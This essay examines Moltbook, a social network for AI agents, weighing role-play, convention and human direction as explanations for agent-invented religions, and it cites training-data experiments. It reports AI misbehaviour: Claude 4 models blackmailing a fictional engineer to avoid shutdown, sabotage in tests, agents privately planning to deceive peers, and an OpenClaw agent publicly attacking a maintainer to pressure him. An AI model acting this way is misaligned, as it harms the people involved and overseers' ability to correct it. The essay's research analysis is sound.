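Text, model weights and the schedule that keeps bringing agents back all provide continuity between instances. Supporters of the role-play reading hold that only the text does, which, taken literally, leaves out the other two. Even if only text lasted, a convention could still survive, since human institutions also rely on records to outlive their members. A chess club can replace everyone over fifty years and still play by its founders' rules, partly because newcomers read the rulebook.

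A norm can lapse even if its text survives. The laws of Hammurabi are still legible on a stone pillar in Paris, but no court enforces them. For the club's rules to continue, new members have to find the rulebook, use it to guide their own conduct and expect other members to do the same. Their conduct must also depend on what the founders wrote, as in Millikan's account.

Agents can meet some of these conditions. A scheduled check-in brings them to the text, and a trial like the one with "tided" could show whether they depend on it. It is harder to establish whether they treat a rule as binding and expect others to follow it. But an instance can form that expectation with no memory of last week, just as a first-time visitor to a library can expect others to be silent within seconds of seeing a "Silence" sign.

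A better argument for the role-play reading is that human institutions have more than records. Their members' time there overlaps, so older members can teach newcomers and notice when someone misquotes the rules. Members also remember being punished or praised. If everyone in the chess club lost their memory each night, anyone who altered the rulebook before morning could change the game, and a member who cheated on Monday would be in good standing on Tuesday unless someone had recorded the cheating.

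Moltbook's agents are closer to this forgetful club than to an ordinary one, although their private notes give them some protection. Their norms would be easier to erase or hijack than ours, but the agents could still have norms, just as a forgetful club that consulted its rulebook every morning would still be following rules.

### Lasting norms and lasting agents

A norm can outlast the agents that follow it, as "TIL" outlasted most of the early accounts that used it. An agent can also outlast a norm, since even one with excellent memory might drop a custom after a week. Najarro and colleagues suggest that an individual agent could be spread across its weights, memory and tools, while norms could take shape in the record of interactions between agents. If so, we can infer little about whether one has persisted from evidence that the other has.

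What agents write about their own persistence is weak evidence too. In OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, a new agent reads that it wakes up fresh each session and that its files are "how you persist". The template also includes an invitation to revise the file as the agent learns who it is. When eudaemon_0 called SOUL.md "A file that says who we are", its wording was very close to the default instructions, which introduce the file as "this is who you are". An agent that describes its files as its self may only be repeating what OpenClaw's developers wrote.

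The difference between a norm and an agent is clearest when an agent is copied. Suppose an owner copies an agent's files to a second computer and runs both copies on the same model. Both have an equal claim to be the agent that visited Moltbook on Monday, so it is unclear which, if either, is the original. The custom of saying "husked" does not have this problem. If both copies keep it, it has two followers instead of one.

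## Why would language models role-play a machine society?

On the role-play reading, an agent that starts a custom such as a machine religion is drawing on stories that models learned before they saw Moltbook. This idea is several years older than the site, and researchers have tested parts of it by changing models' training data.

### From predicting text to playing characters

In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus published *Simulators*, an essay about GPT-3 and similar models, which learned mainly by predicting text. Janus argued that such a model is more like the laws of physics than like an agent. The laws of physics determine how a person moves, but they don't share the person's goals. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. One model can write a thief and the detective chasing her in the same scene, with no stake in which of them succeeds.

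Janus described these characters as "ephemeral" because they can vanish when the scene changes and others can take their place. This leads naturally to the sceptics' view that a character on Moltbook ends with its instance.

A small change to the prompt can make a language model play a different character. Astral Codex Ten retells Janus's story of a user who got a poor answer from GPT, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a much better one. According to Janus, the model first completed an ordinary text about the question, and only the second prompt called for a clever character.

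*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To make a chatbot, a developer can put a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's message, so that the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say.

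The conversation adds to that description and can override it, so a user can lead the model to play a part its developer never intended. The model may play the rejected lover if the conversation resembles a love triangle, or an AI that attacks humans to protect itself if the conversation resembles science fiction. It can play that AI without any hidden wish to attack anyone, because the character appears in its training text.

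Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a model usually picks nothing and just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reply, the model may reveal a different object that fits equally well. The model's own character works in much the same way, in that many characters that fit the text so far remain possible.

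The model could commit to one object by writing it down in hidden notes, according to a footnote in the paper. An OpenClaw agent's memory files can commit it to one character in the same way.

### The assistant as a character

*Simulators* and Shanahan's paper mainly describe models before post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, extend the idea to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They argue that a model first learns to simulate many different people and characters, because predicting how a forum thread will continue requires modelling the participants' goals, temperaments and writing styles. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant.

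Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from surprising side effects of training. When researchers trained models to slip security flaws into code, the models also began to express a desire to harm humans. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that the sort of character who would sabotage a user's code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. If the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider change does not occur.

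Another example is closer to what happened on Moltbook. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, a line about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a goal that leads an AI to take over the world. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded this goal. The model had to supply a secret goal for an AI character and used the best-known one. A request for an AI's religion could work similarly, though here the researchers' line had already said that the model had a secret goal.

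Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory covers. At one extreme, the model is a neutral engine, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, it has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. They also consider whether a story could lead the Assistant to act in ways the character never planned, as in a novel about a helpful machine that slowly becomes corrupt. Similarly, once a forum thread has a founder and a few disciples, agents might add a holy book or a heresy because it naturally continues the story, even if none of them set out to start a religion.

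### How Moltbook sets the scene

Moltbook gives language models several cues for role-play. It resembles Reddit, other AIs are present, and its theme is the lobster, an animal that sheds its shell and grows a new one, which lends itself to talk of death and rebirth. Each cue is compatible with plenty of ordinary posts, but together they suit a story about a machine cult unusually well.

Several weak cues can together make a cult story likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any cues the odds of a model writing a cult story instead of an ordinary helpful post are 1 to 200. The Reddit layout doubles these odds, the presence of other AIs multiplies them by ten, and the lobsters multiply them by five. If the cues work independently, the odds rise by a factor of 100, to 1 to 2, so about one post in three would be a cult story. No single cue would have raised the odds above 1 to 20.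 After the first few sermons, the next agent also sees other agents professing the faith in its feed, which is a stronger cue than any of the original three.

Calling a model an AI agent may have little effect by itself. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested eight models with two surveys of beliefs about the world, designed for people. Adding the instruction "You are an AI agent." had no effect on any of the four broad measures of outlook, such as whether the world is safe, and changed few answers on the longer survey. Telling a model that it was a tax accountant who helped clients evade taxes changed far more. We would expect this if the "AI agent" label has an effect only alongside other cues. But an assistant already tends to answer as an AI, so the instruction may have told it nothing new.

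Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, examined 122,438 posts from Moltbook's first week. They sorted the English titles into 150 topics and then into six themes, and found a notable concentration of posts about agents' identity and consciousness. They attribute this partly to "narrative coherence", or keeping a story consistent. However, they had adopted Shanahan's view that models play characters before they began. Their topics show that agents often wrote about what they were, but provide little evidence of why.

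Published sceptics who saw the agents' behaviour as role-play explained it in different ways. Willison attributed it to science fiction. He also told the New York Times that the content was "complete slop", though he thought the site was evidence that agents had become significantly more powerful in recent months. The Economist, in *A social network for AI agents is full of introspection—and threats* (2026), suggested that the agents were probably reproducing the many social-media exchanges in their training data. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called the phenomenon "AI theater".

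Willison's and The Economist's explanations lead to different predictions. If social media is the main source of the behavior, agents on a beekeeping forum should also produce running jokes, factions and perhaps a mock religion. If science fiction is the main source, the religions should become much rarer when nothing on the page mentions AI. Both could easily contribute, and we can't tell how much each matters by reading Moltbook. Experiments that change a model's training data would tell us more.

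### Changing what models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this from the start of training. They trained four models on about 550 billion tokens each. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The first read ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed about 9% of the main training text, including most writing about AI and stories about villains such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth read ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

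They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two options. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the official goals or secretly to the current AI. The invented documents covered situations like those in only some of the dilemmas. The table gives the share of answers in which each model chose the misaligned option, the one that went against what its developers wanted.

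| Training text | Dilemmas covered by the invented documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the most relevant comparison for Moltbook. They suggest that ordinary writing about AI makes a model more likely to choose what a fictional rogue AI would choose. The filter removed news and technical writing along with fiction, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect came from stories.

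The results do not support a simple rule that more stories about badly behaved AI make models behave worse. Extra documents of this kind made no difference on the dilemmas they did not cover. After all four models went through the same post-training, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of examples of well-behaved AI lasted better. When the prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on those examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs, and choosing between two written options is very different from posting on a forum.

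Anthropic has evidence from a much more capable model. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) now think that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it had learned to expect AIs to act in such stories. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The weights were the same, so the different name seems to have made the model less likely to act as the character Anthropic had trained. Most agents on Moltbook also go by other names, so they might depart from that character more easily too.

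Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. A larger set, which combined positive stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This larger drop can't be attributed to the stories alone, because the other documents taught the principles directly.

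Newer experiments suggest that writing about people matters too. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on documents about people who use AI chatbots. The documents described the same 1,625 kinds of task but gave the users different motives. In one version people used AI mostly to help others, and in another mostly to exploit them.

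The researchers then put agents in groups of five that shared a limited resource. When one agent in each group had been trained on the exploitative version, all 15 groups ran out before the end of a simulated year. In every run, that agent privately planned during the first month to mislead the others. When the one agent had been trained on the helpful version instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. Training on text about misaligned AI produced a different pattern of beliefs and behaviour. Training text can therefore change how models treat one another in a group, even when it is not about rogue machines.

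*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a similar effect from stories that contain no AI. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, someone insults the adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterwards, the model gave this kind of advice in 16% of conversations with a user who turned rude, and never with a user who stayed polite. Without these 100 stories, the rate with rude users was below 1%.

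The assistant did not learn equally from all characters. In another set of stories, helpful characters began talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. It seems to borrow more from characters who resemble it, and those characters can be human. If so, the founders of human joke religions may have influenced behavior on Moltbook as much as film robots did. *Story Imprinting* presents this as a possible conflict with the persona selection model. The conflict seems mild, since Marks and colleagues already say that the Assistant draws on human characters.

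### Conversations between copies of one model

If machine religion comes from the models, it should also appear without a forum. The system card for Claude 4 (2025), Anthropic's report on the models' safety and behaviour, describes conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4 that were told little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity. Many ended in Sanskrit words, emoji or near silence, such as a late message that read only "[Perfect stillness]".

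Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per transcript. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this state a "spiritual bliss" attractor. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. The same state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model was supposed to be doing something else. According to Anthropic, the tendency emerged without intentional training.

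The word "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of the transcripts and also appears in the formula "infinite context, eternal prompt" from *Let There Be Claws*. One shared word is weak evidence, but Claude instances started writing this way without Moltbook. Any Moltbook agents that ran on Claude would have had the tendency before they joined.

It is less clear that fiction explains the drift, because few well-known stories about machines end with two of them exchanging blessings and falling silent. Alexander has suggested another mechanism, in which each instance replies slightly more warmly than its partner did, and the effect builds up over many turns. Under this explanation, the drift starts from the model's temperament, but much of it comes from the conversation itself.

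The set-up also affected how far the conversations went. When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had typically not reached the spiritual phase.

Later work has found the same drift outside Claude. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had six models from six companies each talk with a copy of itself for 60 messages, and several reached the spiritual bliss state. Conversations between copies ended quite differently in Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), where models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Copies of the same model tended to settle into one style whatever the topic, and that style varied from model to model. This also happened when the researchers assigned no sides in the debate.

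Ko and Geiping's evidence for separate styles is uneven. They converted each reply into a list of numbers so that similar texts lay close together. To score how separate a model's style was, they took the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the spread of its own replies. They read a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the squared distance between two groups already includes the spread within each, so even two models with identical styles would score about 2. Ko and Geiping's plots, in which conversations start close together and end in different regions, are more convincing.

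### When different models agree

Agents that run on different models can also resemble one another without any contact. In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' longer survey, which covered 119 positions on topics such as human nature and the purpose of life, the eight models agreed on around half. All of them described a highest state of consciousness that transcends the ego, a shared belief that could make it easier for agents to take up the same religion. The models learn from much of the same text and their developers use similar methods, so their answers are not independent.

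*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found similar agreement in open-ended answers. The researchers prompted models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to keep attending to their own processing and then describe the state they were in. These descriptions were more alike across the three families than descriptions of any comparison state. So if agents running on three companies' models describe their inner lives in matching words on Moltbook, they may not have learned the words from one another.

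This makes it harder to test for shared training by switching to a different model, as in the trial with "husked". The second model may produce the same word because it was trained on much the same text as the first. The experimenter would need to measure how often each model uses the word without seeing the forum, and then how much more often it does so after seeing the posts.

Models also affect one another in conversation. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each tended to move towards the style its partner showed when talking with a copy of itself. Claude Haiku changed little but strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Shared training can't explain these shifts, because each model was compared with how it behaves without the other. Familiar stories don't obviously explain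 them either, since the topics and assigned sides stayed the same when the partner changed.

### Which religion, and why that one?

The role-play reading explains the themes on Moltbook better than the details. Given models' training data, we might expect an invented machine religion to have scripture and tenets. We couldn't have predicted that Crustafarianism would have five tenets and 64 prophets, or that the agents would call themselves molts. We also couldn't have predicted the terms that agents coined on a public wiki.

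A defender of the role-play explanation could reply that the page is part of the scene, so once one agent has written five tenets, others playing along will keep to five. This is reasonable, but it means the number passed from one agent's text to the next. Training can supply an arbitrary detail, as it did with the bees, but not one newer than the training data. Role-play can explain those newer details only in combination with copying or convention. The familiar story makes agents receptive to a machine religion, and the text on the page determines which one they adopt.

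### Explaining too much

Language models are trained on text about nearly every kind of character, so almost any behaviour can look like role-play after the fact. An observer could say that agents that plot against humans are playing the Terminator, that agents that thank one another are playing kindly robots, and that dull agents are playing Reddit users.

Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said that it was true. People rarely behave like this. The researchers' best guess is that the model was trying to portray a character with contradictory traits and failed. That may be right, but if a theory counts both good and bad performances as acting, some other kind of evidence must be able to count against it. They accept that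 behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character would do so.

Researchers can test role-play explanations by making predictions in advance. Kutasov and colleagues' test with different names is a good example, because the name might have made no difference. For Moltbook, researchers could show the same forum page to models trained with and without writing about AI. If science fiction is the main source, the models trained without that writing should produce far fewer machine prayers. Tice and colleagues have released their models, which are too weak to run as agents but could continue a page of posts. Researchers could also remove the cues from the page one at a time. If agents founded religions just as often on a plain forum that never mentioned AI or lobsters, explanations based on stories about machines would be much less plausible.

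### Real actions by a played character

Shanahan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that once a model can affect the world, for example by sending email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". Alexander makes much the same point with his story of the barbarian who robs a bank.

This has since happened with the software that most Moltbook agents use. Anthropic (2026) recounts how an OpenClaw agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent may well have been playing the familiar character of a machine with a grievance, but the maintainer still had to deal with a real article about himself.

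The explanation matters more for prevention. If an agent attacks someone because the situation resembles a story about a wronged machine, its developer could train it on better stories, as Kutasov and colleagues did, or its owner could change the cues in its prompt. If the agent learned from other agents to attack maintainers who reject code, someone would also have to deal with the posts it learned from.

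## How much did human owners and the platform determine?

The role-play and coordination readings both depend on agents having chosen what to post on Moltbook. But a sermon or slogan that came from an owner or the platform could look like the agents' own idea.

### Owners and their fleets

Moltbook's database showed 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that its researchers found a key to the whole database at the end of January, in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so one person with a short program could have added millions. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

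The average of 88 agents per owner is a poor guide to who wrote the posts, because most registered agents never posted. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, found that only 20,894 agents had posted by 2 February, not far above the number of owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data run to 9 March, found 106,916 X (formerly Twitter) accounts linked to agents, all but eight of which had a single agent. However, one person can open many X accounts, and about 71% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description. Some people may therefore have run several agents through separate accounts.

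One apparent fleet of four accounts, with names such as EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. That was about a third of the comments that Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, had collected by then. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li thinks one person ran all four. However, their comments varied more than most accounts' did, and Li accepts that there may have been several operators. Counts of how often a phrase appears on Moltbook need to allow for accounts like these, since one person's script can make a phrase look like a popular custom.

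### People posing as agents

People could also post without an agent, because Moltbook had no way to check whether a post came from an AI. They could send the site the same kind of web request that agents send. Wired reporter Reece Rogers did this in early February by copying the agents' commands. According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*, this was pretty easy with help from ChatGPT.

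The database flaw also exposed the secret key of every registered agent, so anyone who found it could post under any agent's name. Wiz edited an existing post to show that a stranger could do that too. Moltbook closed the last of these security holes at 01:00 UTC on 1 February. We can't be sure that the named agents wrote the posts made before then, including the first ones about Crustafarianism, or that the wording is original.

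Later in February, Moltbook began requiring a puzzle meant to keep people out. The agent has to find an arithmetic problem in text full of stray symbols and answer it within five minutes. But a person can give the puzzle to a chatbot.

The Verge reported that several high-profile accounts belonged to people with something to promote. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* describes swarms of bots built to sway the voting and make money, largely directed by the people prompting them.

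The most famous screenshots are weak evidence about agents, but they are also an unusual sample, because people who wanted attention had much more reason to fake a machine uprising than a complaint about a spreadsheet. Stewart told the Associated Press that the site had posts written by people, posts written by AI, and "some kind of middle thing", in which a person guided the topic and the AI did the writing.

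### What agents take from their owners

Owners can have a large effect on what an agent writes without dictating its posts. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. They started from a default agent and changed the character described in SOUL.md, the language model, or the operating rules. Average length per post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words across the four agents with special characters, 96 to 216 across four other models, and 66 to 93 across four sets of rules. An agent called Contrarian used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the default agent.

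These results show what an owner can do, but they don't establish how typical owners behaved. The researchers picked extreme characters, including an Oracle that was supposed to speak rarely, and tried each on only one agent. Every scheduled prompt also reminded these agents to behave "per your SOUL.md personality".

An agent starts with a character even if its owner keeps the default settings. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", which could lead an agent to write about its identity without influence from science fiction or other agents.

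Luo and colleagues studied ordinary owners by comparing 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X, using 43 measures of topic, values, emotion and style. The agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, and even agents with no public description showed their owners' habits. Luo and colleagues think agents pick up these traits from everyday conversations and from files on the owner's computer.

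A private SOUL.md could also explain the resemblance, since an agent without a public description may still have detailed instructions. Luo and colleagues also state that the owners' posts on X all came before the agents joined Moltbook, which would rule out the agents influencing those posts. But they collected each owner's latest posts on 7 February and did not exclude the most recent ones, so some may have been written that week about what the agents had said.

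### Telling people from agents by their timing

Li tried to estimate from the timing of posts how many accounts people were directing. An agent that checks Moltbook on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. This number, the coefficient of variation, is 0 when the gaps are all equal and rises as they become more uneven. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as self-running and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

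Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts in the data had the five posts Li required. Li classified 15.3% of these as self-running, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. In Li's version of 7 February, five days earlier, the shares were 26.5%, 36.8% and 36.7%. Li attributes the change to a longer observation period and to leaving out the times of comments. The human-influenced share rose by about half between the two versions, so neither gives a firm estimate.

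The method can easily misclassify a self-running agent as one that a person is directing. Suppose an agent posts on each scheduled visit independently with probability p. The gaps between its posts then average 1/p visits, with a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so the coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). This is below 0.5 only if p is above three quarters. An agent that posts on one visit in five scores about 0.89 and counts as mixed, even though nobody has intervened.

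Interruptions raise the score further. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, but ten four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap, caused by a site outage, would give it a score of about 1.5 and classify it as human-influenced. As Li describes it, the procedure uses all of an account's posts in order, so it would include such a gap. The switch to 30-minute visits on 5 February, in the middle of the period Li studied, could also raise scores. Ten four-hour gaps followed by ten half-hour gaps give a score of 0.78.

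Zerhoudi and colleagues have direct evidence that accounts with irregular timing can be automated. They measured the timing of posts and comments for the 100 busiest accounts still active in March, and 99 were irregular. Most of these accounts acted far too quickly for a person. The busiest took 58,995 actions, with a typical gap of 0.012 seconds between them.

Li acknowledges that a person can schedule prompts at regular intervals, so human-directed activity can also be mistaken for autonomous activity. Wilson and colleagues' agents ran every 20 minutes, but the researchers had written some of the agents' characters. Regular timing is therefore weak evidence that an agent's ideas are its own.

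### The outage

Li tests the method mainly against an outage that followed the discovery of the database flaw. Moltbook reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first, and that the method had therefore detected a real difference.

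This check has several problems. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that the self-running share jumped to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did. The 36.9% figure comes from the earlier classification, and the later one puts 54.8% of accounts in the irregular group. Any account that posted both before and soon after the outage has a long gap in its record, which alone could cause it to be classified as irregular. And if every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, an early return shows only that the owner was paying attention. The owner might then have left the agent to write without direction.

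The dates of the outage are uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end are 68 hours apart. The four heavy commenters alone wrote 101 comments on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

Li's other checks have weakened. In the first version, accounts with irregular timing used more promotional language and more often belonged to owners with no followers on X. Li took this agreement as support for the method. In the larger dataset, neither promotional language nor type of owner was significantly associated with timing. Li now treats them as separate aspects of human involvement. That may be right, but they then no longer support Li's interpretation of the timing.

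### Who started the viral themes?

Li also searched for the first account to mention each of six themes: consciousness, Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency, hostility to humans, secret languages and the phrase "my human". The accounts that first mentioned consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency posted irregularly. The first to express hostility to humans had a mixed posting pattern, and Li could not classify the first accounts for the other two themes by their timing. Because no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven.

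The sample is too small to support this conclusion. Only 15.3% of the accounts that Li could class were self-running, so there is a 51% chance that four picked at random would include none. The search also relied on keywords such as "existence" and "prophet", and the first post to contain one of these words did not necessarily start anything.

Li also cites the fall in each theme's share of posts after the outage. Hostility to humans fell the most, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, and Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% to 0.18%. Li thinks these themes had depended on people's continued effort. That may be right, but novelty wears off among agents as well as people, and growth in advertising would have reduced every other theme's share.

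The origin of the phrase "my human" is clearer. Agents used it to refer to their owners in 17.2% of posts before the outage. Li attributes the phrase to the platform because Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today".

### A busy site with little conversation

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the platform's influence in much more detail. Their dataset of 1.3 million posts covers 40 days, from 27 January to 9 March. They found very little that resembled conversation. In 91.4% of the threads that received a comment, the original poster never commented, and in 85.6%, no comment received a reply. Posts that received a comment usually got the first one within a minute.

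Over time, agents also rarely responded to those who had responded to them. The researchers counted a link from one agent to another whenever the first had responded to the second, and only 3.3% of the 1,151,825 links were reciprocated. They cite figures of 22% to 60% for human platforms. The true numbers for Moltbook may be somewhat higher, because the site made it hard to download comments deep in a thread, and the researchers recovered full threads for only 7,243 of the busiest posts.

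Agents seldom conversed, partly because the checklist they fetched from Moltbook had no step for checking replies to their own posts until about 1 March. The lack of conversation is therefore weak evidence that agents cannot hold one.

The instructions may also have determined where agents posted. Every example of a post in the archived instructions used the submolt m/general, and 63.4% of all posts were made there. Automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens made up nearly two thirds of those posts, so ordinary agents account for only part of the pattern. Still, a new agent that copied the example would have posted in m/general without having seen any other agent do so.

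### Six changes to the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the 41 copies of Moltbook's instruction files that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had saved. They identified six changes and measured what agents did before and after each one.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | A visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | The share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
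| 8 February | Caps on what agents may do in their first 24 hours | New agents' posts and comments on their first day fell from 33 to 4 on average |
| 14 February | No promotion of cryptocurrency in m/general | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzles before a post appears, and looser rules on following other agents | Daily posts rose by 160%, and the share of spam nearly doubled |
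| About 1 March | A redesigned checklist, including advice not to post just because time has passed | Daily posts fell by 48% |

Several of these changes had large effects almost immediately, while Moltbook's gentler advice seemed to have none. The files had long recommended that agents upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers, yet 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits and explicit steps change agents' behavior, but agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist.

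The difference may depend as much on where an instruction is stored as on its wording. Agents fetched the checklist on every visit, so its steps were always in their context windows. Much of the advice was in a separate reference file, which an agent might not have opened since registering.

Every agent was subject to the same changes, so the researchers had no comparison group, and some of the effects are less clear than they look. After the cryptocurrency rule, the share of cryptocurrency posts in m/general fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. By these figures, other posts there fell by about 79%, nearly as much as the cryptocurrency posts, so the rule probably explains little of the drop. New agents' first-day comments fell from about 29 to fewer than one, although the new caps allowed 20. The limit of 100 comments a day evidently did not stop EnronEnjoyer, which wrote tens of thousands in one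 day less than a week later.

The redesigned checklist only partly fits the researchers' rule. It told agents to upvote every post or comment they genuinely enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. It also made replying to activity on their own posts the first priority, but agents took part in no more of their own threads than before. The advice against posting out of habit coincided with the largest fall in posting, even though it was not a hard limit. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, so they may have missed later effects.

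We can be fairly confident that whoever edits the instructions strongly influences how often agents post and what they do during a visit. There is weaker evidence that agents follow every explicit step and ignore all advice. Some features, such as a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary, stayed the same through all six changes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these to the models.

### Commands, norms and borrowed customs

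An agent that upvotes because its checklist includes upvoting is not following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because it would do the same even if no other agent upvoted or expected it to. Supporters of the coordination reading therefore need to check the agents' instructions before counting a shared habit as a norm. That check rules out the phrase "my human" as evidence, and probably the crowding into m/general too.

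They also have to explain why agents so rarely penalised one another. Only 1,084 downvotes appear across the 6.7 million comments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. *MoltNet*, however, found that agents did object in words. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed only 0.01% of the links between messages as disagreement, but their software was trained on human debates and could have missed politely worded objections from AI assistants.

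A command can still give rise to a convention. In 1967, Sweden's government ordered drivers to switch from the left side of the road to the right, and Swedes now keep right mainly because everyone else does. Moltbook's operators could test whether something similar happened there by deleting a step from the checklist and seeing whether agents kept doing it longer if they still saw other agents doing it in their posts.

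Human authorship also removes some of the evidence for the role-play reading, because a machine prophecy that a person wrote word for word doesn't show which stories models tend to continue. But many owners probably only chose a role and left the model to play it, so the same post can be both directed by a person and role-played by a model.

A human origin doesn't rule out coordination either. Suppose an owner invents "husked" as a joke and has one agent post it, and 500 agents with other owners then take it up because they expect their readers to know it. The custom would have spread among agents even though a person invented the word. Li argues that human influence fades within about two replies, which would make such a spread unlikely. However, the main evidence is that replies get shorter. In threads that human-influenced accounts started, the average length fell from 119 words in the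 post to 16 in a reply to a reply, which is still long enough to include "husked" or "amen".

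## Did other agents adopt the invented religions and languages?

An agent can announce a religion or language in a single post, but other agents have adopted it only if they keep using it, ideally without reminders from the founder. Crustafarianism has the fullest record of what happened after the announcement.

### The founding of Crustafarianism

The earliest post Li found about the religion went up at 20:40 UTC on 29 January, the day after Moltbook opened. It announced that the Church of Molt was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain". There were 64 seats, so the founder had presumably taken the first. Astral Codex Ten identifies the founder and First Prophet as an agent called Memeothy.

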